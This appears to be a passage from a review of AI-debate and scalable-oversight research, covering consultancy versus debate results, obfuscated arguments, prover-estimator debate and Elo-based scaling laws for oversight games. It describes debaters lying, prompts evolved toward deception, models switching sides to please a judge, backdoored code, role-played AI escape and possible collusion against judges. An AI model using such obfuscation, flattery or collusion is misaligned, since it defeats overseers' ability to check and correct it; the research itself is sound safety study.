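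This is better evidence that truth has an advantage than the experiments with prompted models, because the training rewarded successful lies as much as successful honesty. But 4 points is a modest gain from a large increase in skill. The debaters were also much smaller than their judge, whose only handicap was that it couldn't read the story, so the experiment can't show what happens when debaters reason better than the judge. In 2026, researchers began training debaters on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge.

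### Quotation or better checking

The link between stronger debaters and more accurate judges is clearest when the judge can't read the text, so researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from debaters quoting useful passages and how much from better checking of arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the debate. The judge was less accurate with arguments but no verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations.

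Extra rounds of argument didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. Kenton and colleagues infer from this that pointing out an opponent's mistakes may not help on this task, although that is one of the main reasons for holding a debate. They also doubt that people supervising a very capable AI would have a tool like the one that verified the quotations.

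Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects by adding two new forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the software combines the two assessments. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's, so the two sides can respond to each other only in debate.

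| Format | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The other side's case, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Each side sees and can answer the other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The other two can't all come from rebuttal, because the debaters had also trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions.

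Competition was still useful because it gave each debater a reason to quote passages that the other left out. A consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent and can leave out the passage that would expose the error. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong in the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. An opponent is therefore useful when an AI has read far more than its supervisor, such as after searching thousands of documents, provided the supervisor can check the quotations.

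Stronger debaters may also lead judges to better answers partly because of how they quote. In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations and invented fewer. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained also learned to quote more. Kenton and colleagues found that judges' accuracy hardly rose with debaters' strength when there was nothing to quote. But debate helped some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, all of which could see everything. Quotation therefore can't explain every gain from debate, but it could explain most of the rise in accuracy with debater strength in the 2024 studies.

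### How consultancy can flatter debate

In most of these studies, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which helps explain the downward slope that Khan and colleagues found for consultancy. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, so accuracy must fall toward 50% as consultants become very persuasive.

Let c be how often the judge believes a consultant who defends the right answer, and w how often the judge believes one who defends the wrong answer. Then:

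consultant's win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

If the win rate is 90%, c and w add up to 1.8. Since c can't be more than 1, w must be at least 0.8, and accuracy can't be higher than 60%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such ceiling, because when a model debates a copy of itself, exactly one copy wins, however persuasive they are.

According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in the earlier study sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described that judge as "way too exploitable". Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge, whose accuracy under consultancy no longer fell as the consultant improved, though it didn't rise either. The evidence that persuasive consultants make judges less accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence that persuasive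 debaters make them more accurate, at least where a text is hidden from the judge.

Comparing judges' answers with their own earlier ones avoids this problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it before and after getting help from AI. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a consultancy in which the consultant was right half the time. The rule about wrong answers could explain why consultancy did so badly, but not why debate improved accuracy, since the researchers measured that gain against the judges' own first answers.

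Fabien Roger proposed another solution in his 2024 post *Open consultancy*. He argued that open consultancy could work even with a model that might be scheming, as long as training made the model's answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Like debate, it works only if the most convincing answer is usually the true one.

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy, because the model usually picked the right answer and they did well to trust it. When the model picked the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in open debate, but they also rejected more right answers. Comparing overall accuracy can therefore hide the value of debate, which is greatest where the model is often wrong or where rewarding a wrong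 answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

In an online discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger pointed out that an experiment with prompted models couldn't settle whether a model rewarded in training for being convincing would still defend the answer it believes.

### Debaters that believe what they say

A debater that sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the true one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief, which they admit is a fairly weak test of belief.

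The models then debated each other on both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher ratings when they defended the position they had given earlier. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained substantially from defending their own position, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did especially badly when they argued against theirs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

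Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. It chose the same side of a given dilemma in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If models from different companies tend to share moral views, a debater would win more often when arguing its own view because the judge held it too. This explanation also fits a second test, in which GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing which matched the model's view. GPT-5 preferred the arguments against that view, finding them clearer and more relevant. The models seem to have argued at least as well for positions they had rejected, but won less often with them.

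Before some debates, the researchers told the model that the judge was likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose a side. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge would like. Without the description of the judge, they rarely did. This is relevant to Roger's question because even models that hadn't been trained to persuade didn't reliably defend what they believed once they knew what the judge wanted to hear.

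These results don't measure whether debate leads to true answers, because the questions had no true answers. At most, they show that models have an advantage when they argue for what they believe. That advantage would help judges find the truth only on questions where the models' beliefs are mostly correct.

### Selecting for persuasion

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them for helping the judge find the right answer. The researchers left the models unchanged and improved the prompts that told them how to argue. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 rounds, the software discarded the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote new prompts based on the rest. The seventh family, for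 inept arguing, kept its worst prompts instead, as a check on the method.

In one version, the researchers kept prompts that won debates. In the other, they kept pairs of prompts if the judge reached the correct answer when the two sides used them. They then measured the generalisation gap, which is how much accuracy falls between the questions used for selection and new ones. Selecting prompts that won debates gave a smaller gap in most of their tests, by up to 13.94 percentage points, and accuracy on new questions was often as good or better.

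The largest difference came from selecting prompts on only three questions. A pair of prompts can score well on so few questions by luck, and selecting for correct answers favors those lucky pairs. Selecting for persuasion doesn't use the answers, so it can't overfit to them in this way. With 100 questions, the difference ranged from about half a point to three points, and for one of the three model sizes, selecting for correct answers had the smaller gap. A small gap also doesn't mean high accuracy, since a prompt that works equally badly on old and new questions has no gap.

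The study also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters' prompts had higher ratings. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.89 on new questions. However, that test had only ten questions. It also included the prompts bred to argue badly, so some of the correlation may show only that very weak debaters don't help a judge. As in most of the earlier studies, the judge couldn't read the story.

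Winning prompts did not always become more honest. In an example run with 100 questions, the logic prompts led for most of the 20 rounds, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The deception prompts had started with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", and later versions told the debater to boast of its expertise and claim that most authorities agreed with it. Reedi and colleagues recommend rewarding correct answers as well as persuasion, because selecting for persuasion alone can encourage deception.

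## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

In most debate experiments, anyone who has read the story being debated can find the passage that contradicts a lie. Other lies are much harder to expose. Debate protects the judge only if exposing a falsehood takes about as much effort as constructing it. The debaters are usually copies of one model, with the same knowledge and computing time, so if lying takes less work, the liar can use the spare time to hide the lie better. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Two years later, the problem arose when people debated physics questions.

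### The physics debates

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). The questions included physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers wanted judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. The first judges they recruited online were often inattentive, so later judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

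Dishonest debaters used a series of tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. Some debaters stayed vague about their weak points, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others used an ambiguous word and decided later what it had meant. A developer could prevent this by saving a copy of a model when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

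Liars could also win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. The researchers replaced this rule with one under which debaters score best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

One trick still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few steps are wrong and neither knows which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence was a set of worked examples, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the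 flaws.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold, and 99 of them are true. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he knows a step is wrong, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. The rules let him attack one step, so he finds the error in 1 debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge checks a step, finds nothing wrong with it and sides with Alice, so training would reward the false claim.

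If the steps are too hard for the judge to check directly, Alice splits the step Bob picks into another 100 steps. Bob now has to choose correctly twice, so his chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and with a third level to 1 in a million. The judge could expose the error by checking all one million steps, but debate is supposed to save the judge that work.

The judge can't reject Alice's argument just because Bob says it contains a hidden error, since a dishonest Bob can say the same when all 100 of her steps are true. To the judge, that debate looks almost identical to one in which a single step is false, because any step the judge checks in the flawed argument is 99% likely to be right. A judge who can't tell the two apart will either often accept false claims or throw out sound arguments.

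Honest arguments in the physics debates really were this long. One had about 30 claims when it was less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Alice can build her argument without knowing where it fails. She picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. She asserts it, argues that it supports her answer, and defends each part in the same way.

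In formal logic, this method can leave exactly one false step. Let F be the false claim and A a statement that is as likely to be true as false. Alice asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, only the first statement is false, since logicians count a conditional as true when its first part is false. Alice can split both statements again in a similar way. After seven rounds, she has 128 statements, and any of them could be the false one.

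### A number whose factors nobody can find

Number theory gives an example of knowing that an error exists without being able to find it. A composite number is the product of smaller whole numbers, such as 91, which is 7 × 13. Some tests show that a number is composite without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the 7 or the 13. A refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly handles numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

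Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number. Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob has run a quick primality test, so he knows at least one of these statements is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices. To refute Alice's argument, he would therefore have to be able to factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do.

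Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a real judge. Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard, so his failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such obvious giveaway.

An honest expert may also know something from experience without having a short proof of it. To convince a lay judge, the expert has to build a long argument from simple steps, and may not be able to spot errors in such an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that those debaters can verify. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

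### Why stronger debaters are not enough

A better model can check more steps, but in self-play the liar is the same model, so it improves too. Suppose a new model can check ten steps in the time the old one took to check one. Bob now finds the error in the old 100-step argument 10% of the time. But Alice can now write 1,000 steps, which brings his chance back to 1%. His chance depends on the number of steps he can check relative to the number Alice can write, so making both debaters stronger may not improve it.

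More computing power can help the liar more than the honest debater. Doubling the number of digits makes a standard primality test take roughly eight times as long, but published factoring methods slow down much more. A model with more computing power can therefore ask about numbers that are further beyond its ability to factor, while still knowing that factors exist.

Greater ability can help if it lets the debater see where an argument goes wrong. In an online discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes pointed out that mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a step in a primality proof is right, but nothing comparable for guessing which range contains a factor. A stronger model may have such concepts in more subjects. But it may also know more things for which no short, human-readable argument exists, such as how to translate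 a language it has learned only from untranslated text.

The honest debater is worse off if the liar alone gets stronger. Irving wrote in the same discussion that the theoretical repairs need something like a rule that "B knows what A knows". If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may be able to build arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Writing out the whole argument

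In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power. Alice writes out her complete argument in steps that a person could check, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer put off explaining a hard step. If her argument has 100 steps, Bob can read them all and find the wrong one. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out a search through more numbers than any computer could list.

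If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is.

The guarantee requires an argument that people can, at least in principle, check step by step and that a model can write out in full. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about each step. The theorem also assumes that human judgments, taken together, give the right answer.

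People often disagree about individual steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version that uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves one out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw and loses otherwise.

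This version also requires the conclusion to be robust to small errors in these probabilities. If each probability is off by at most ε, the chance of a given final answer must change by less than Kε, where K is a fixed number. For example, the average of a thousand yes-or-no answers barely changes if a few answers are wrong. But a single mistake can change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so this version of debate can't settle that question.

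When the conclusion is robust, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgments needed is fixed but can still be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published proof gives about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Proofs like this are usually written to show that the number doesn't grow with the size of the problem, with little effort to keep it small.

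In practice, the biggest obstacle is likely to be the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned a quick way to answer a question, but whose reasoning might be as long as its training data if written out for people to read. If the model needs 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Alice could instead write her own 1,000 steps and explain only the one Bob challenges, for a total of 2,000. But Bob may not know which of the first 1,000 to challenge, so she can obfuscate again.

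The post also describes an attempted fix in which Bob tests whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes in secret and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. If she answers wrongly, he has shown that her confident claims about factors can't be trusted. However, Bob can't always create a test problem that he knows the answer to and that Alice can't distinguish from the real one. Alice can also answer "I don't know", and the researchers had no general way to show that this counts against her original argument.

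### Putting a probability on each part

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits up the claim. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The version below comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

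1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. The software calculates what these probabilities imply for the whole claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if that figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
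5. Alice picks one part, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. When a part is simple enough, a person judges it directly, and Alice gains or loses by how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

On average, Alice's reward in each round is

weight × call × (new probability − Bob's earlier probability)

where her call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the person's verdict counts as a probability of 1 or 0. Later rounds have larger weights. At the start, Alice also gets a small reward in proportion to how likely Bob thinks her answer is. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

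Bob knows that the earlier claim with 100 steps is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He doesn't know which step is wrong, so he says that exactly one is, and that it could equally be any of them. This makes each step 99% likely to be true but leaves no chance that all of them are, which matches his first answer. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the last round has a weight of 1, she gains 0.01 in the 99 debates out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the other one, so her gains and losses cancel out.

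In the original game, Alice won 99% of these debates because Bob didn't know where the error was. Here his ignorance doesn't put him at a disadvantage, because his probabilities already reflect it. Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows something about the steps that he doesn't. For example, if she knew which step was wrong, she could pick it and say that 99% was too high. But if Bob also knew, he would already have given that step a low probability.

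Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if Alice hides her errors, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't reliably fault, using not much more computation than she does. But the limit on his computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᵠ when a claim has q parts, which is 128 for two parts and about ten billion for ten. The theorem is therefore useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts, and a 100-step argument would need several levels of splitting.

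The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob but doesn't give a practical way to find it. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers for the questions that matter, so training would have to find the strategy another way. Because Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays, the researchers suggest training him several times for each change to Alice.

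### Why the argument must be stable

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right, which is harder if her argument is delicate. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each step 99%. His estimate for each step is only one percentage point too low, but together these errors let him reject a true claim. Alice can pick any step, argue that 99% is too low, and earn 0.01, but she gets no opening reward because Bob dismissed her answer at the start.

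Whether Bob gains from this lie depends on how the rounds are weighted. Each round counts ρ (rho) times as much as the one before, where ρ is a number the developer chooses. With one split and ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, so Bob gives up 0.01 to avoid losing 0.0625. With ρ = 100, the opening reward is only 0.0001, so he would lose more by lying than he would save. But then the reward for a right answer is tiny compared with the gains and losses in the last round, and it would take a very large number of debates to detect it in training.

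The stability assumption limits how large ρ has to be. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug say it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, one error is enough to break it, so ρ is 100.

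Li and colleagues show that ρ also measures how hard it is for Bob to catch a lie. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, but most don't. She must be misrepresenting at least a quarter of the papers she cites in support, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misrepresented one by checking a supporting paper at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, she may be misrepresenting only one, and he may need to check all 50. When each part has to be split again, Bob's overall chance is the product of his chances at each split.

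| Argument | Chance of finding an error with one random check | ρ | Scale of the search after three levels (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps must hold | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 in 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Two-thirds of papers support the claim | 1 in 4 | 4 | 64 |

Stability matters for accepting true claims, but not for rejecting false ones. A dishonest Alice still loses on average if her argument is unstable, but so does an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument, even if both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because her difficulty was always how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Rejecting both kinds protects the judge from false claims but also excludes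 many right answers.

The protocol by Li and colleagues, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. When Alice splits a claim, Bob can win by showing that her split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he challenges a part chosen at random, with odds set by a formula. If he repeats this enough times, he almost certainly catches any lie. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

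Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. Delicate arguments therefore require a lot of resources under any such protocol, and a protocol that required fewer would have to use some structure in the way people judge.

Debate may not need an opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human judgments. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) criticise debate for assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They design proofs in which a single untrusted model answers a checker's questions. In one version, for stable arguments, the checker can test a sample of the human judgments instead of all of them. However, this method needs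 a complete description of the calculation in advance, whereas the protocol by Li and colleagues lets Alice split the problem as the debate goes on.

### Which questions fit

Doubly-efficient debate suits work whose reasoning a model can write out in full, such as a contract with a justification for each clause or a review of a few hundred studies. It can also handle a long mathematical proof in which every step matters, as long as the whole proof is available. It works poorly when a model has learned to recognise a pattern from millions of examples but can't turn that knowledge into an argument of manageable length.

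Prover-estimator debate suits conclusions with many separate pieces of support. A programmer model could submit code with enough tests that a few weak ones wouldn't matter. If it submitted one enormous function that was probably full of bugs, Bob could give low probabilities to its claims without finding any of the bugs. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts in the proof language Lean and using debate for the rest.

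Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence for a claim can make the argument for it stable. But someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, and a judge may not know that several studies share a faulty data set. Brown-Cohen and Irving also leave open how often real questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks some honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

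### From theorems to trained models

These results show that good strategies exist, but training may not find them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. In some of their mathematical examples, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make only a limited number of mistakes. A few wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate damage. For any number d greater than 1, they construct a problem in which a learner with a perfect judge needs to make only d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

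The case for these protocols still rests on proofs rather than experiments with trained language models. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving called designing a workable training setup the biggest empirical question. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made recommendations for such experiments but reported no results. The most similar practical work that Li and colleagues mention is a training method for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

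Ordinary debate experiments don't show how common obfuscated arguments are either. In hidden-text debates, a single quotation can often expose a lie, so the liar has little chance to hide an error among many plausible steps. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had lacked the power to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes wants future experiments to use well-trained judges who spend a long time on each question, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Testing only whether debate beats a baseline requires many examples, which pushes researchers toward short, cheap debates where a long obfuscated argument is unlikely to appear.

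## How far the debaters can outstrip the judge

In theory, debaters can be vastly more capable than the judge, but most debate experiments pair models that are one size or one generation apart. Developers need to know what happens at gaps between these extremes, because the gap between models and human judges keeps growing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Claims about overseeing AI had mostly come without figures, but they point out that regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. A US nuclear reactor, for example, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damaging its core.

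### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game in which an overseer tries to catch or stop a model, usually a stronger one, that is trying to get past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, as Khan and colleagues did for debaters. A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

In every game, a model gets one rating as overseer and another as opponent. A separate rating of its general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. An overseer with the easier job may beat a much stronger model most of the time, so a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't have to mean a 9% chance of successful oversight.

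The researchers expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler, so below some level extra ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises with ability. Eventually it stops rising, because the player already plays as well as anyone can. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. If g is a model's general rating, its rating in the game is:

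- a low constant, when g is below a threshold g₁
- that constant plus α × (g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- a high constant, when g is above g₂

The slope α measures how much general ability helps. If α is 2, a model that gains 50 points in general ability gains 100 points in the game.

The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The ratings roughly followed the expected curve and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. The weaker models fitted the curve less well, perhaps because people voting on Chatbot Arena reward answers they like, not only answers that show ability.

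If judging debates follows the same curve, a judge below the first threshold gains little from debate, and improving it slightly won't help. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, may have been below that threshold.

### Four games, including debate

Engels and colleagues then tested models in four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | What the overseer must do | What happens as general ability rises |
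|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer | Judges improve, debaters get no better at misleading them |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does |

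In the debate game, two debaters defended opposing answers over three rounds, and the judge read the transcript and chose between them. When a question came with a source text, the judge couldn't see the text. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. The researchers also used 20 questions from each of three other datasets. They paired judges and debaters from 13 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in early 2025.

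Here the debaters share one rating, which goes up when the judge chooses wrongly, whereas in the study by Khan and colleagues a debater's rating measured how often the judge chose its answer. The shared rating stayed about level from the weakest debaters to the strongest. Engels and colleagues expected this because a stronger model argues better on both sides, so the improvements cancel out. The judge's rating rose with the judge's general ability. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no questions neither rating changed much.

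Within the range they tested, making the debaters stronger didn't overwhelm the judge, but it didn't help the judge either. The lack of help is less encouraging than the result from Khan and colleagues, but close to what Kenton and colleagues found when nothing was hidden. The judge's ability mattered instead. With only twenty questions per dataset, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of debater strength in either direction.

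In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger models were more successful attackers. The attacker had to change a program so that it still passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input. However, overseers were just as likely to find a working backdoor whether a strong or a weak model had written it. A model can therefore become far more capable than its overseer in general without getting much better at deceiving it, at least when it has only been prompted to deceive, not trained to.

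### A chain of overseers

If the gap is too large for one overseer, developers could put other models in between. People would check a slightly stronger model until they trusted it, that model would check one slightly stronger than itself, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed, because a model that fools its overseer goes on to oversee the next model.

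The researchers worked out when this trade is worth making. In the simplest case, both players gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and L the overseer's lead in the game when both players have the same general ability. Then:

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, and the overseer has a 400-point lead when the players are equally able.

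| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps do much better than one, but eight do worse than four, because each step is only a little safer and there are twice as many chances to fail. Engels and colleagues show that when a game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps is about D × ln(10) / 400, where D is the gap in points. That is one step for every 174 points, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

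A chain of intermediate models helps only if the overseer has such a lead, meaning that checking is easier than deceiving for players of equal ability. If L is zero, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but only 6% of the time in two steps of 200 points, because both steps must succeed. Debate itself relies on a similar assumption, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

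### What the 51.7% figure means

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the lines they had fitted to the four games and used it to find the best number of steps for each. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the predicted chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

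Debate has a higher success rate than the other three games mostly because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, whereas a player making random moves almost never wins any of the others. Engels and colleagues say this is why the prediction for debate levels off at about 50%. A success rate of 51.7% is therefore weak evidence that debate can work across a 400-point gap.

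The flat line for debaters also limits what a chain can add. If the line were perfectly flat, making the first step smaller would not make the debaters any less misleading to the first judge, and each extra step would only add another chance of failure. Only a better first judge could then improve the results.

The predictions also go well beyond the data. The tested models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no judge in the study faced debaters 400 points ahead of it. The researchers ran only single steps, never a chain. To extend the lines, they assumed that no model reaches the upper plateau, although their theory includes one. If judges stop improving at some point, intermediate judges beyond that point add nothing. If debaters become much better at misleading judges at some untested level, the line for debaters will turn upward and the predictions will be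 too optimistic.

Multiplying the chances is also valid only if the steps are independent. Real overseers in a chain might be successive versions of one model and miss the same things. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence could make errors better or worse. They also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Using debate as a link in such a chain has a further difficulty. The overseer wins the debate game by getting a question right, whereas in Wargames it wins by stopping an escape, which is at least the kind of event a developer worries about. A judge who gets one answer right has not learned whether the debaters can be trusted to oversee a stronger model. For that, the debate would have to be about the debaters themselves, or the verdicts would have to train them to be honest, and the study did neither.

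The ratings also can't show how many points separate a human judge from a frontier model, because people have no Chatbot Arena rating. The study is most useful for its method, which a developer could use to measure how overseers and opponents improve in a realistic task. The developer could then prefer tasks where the overseer starts ahead and improves faster.

The required success rates are also far higher than any of these. Engels and colleagues consider a case where developers must repeat the process regularly and a single failure means permanent loss of control. With a 99% success rate per round, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half after 69 rounds. With a 51.7% success rate, it falls to 27% after two.

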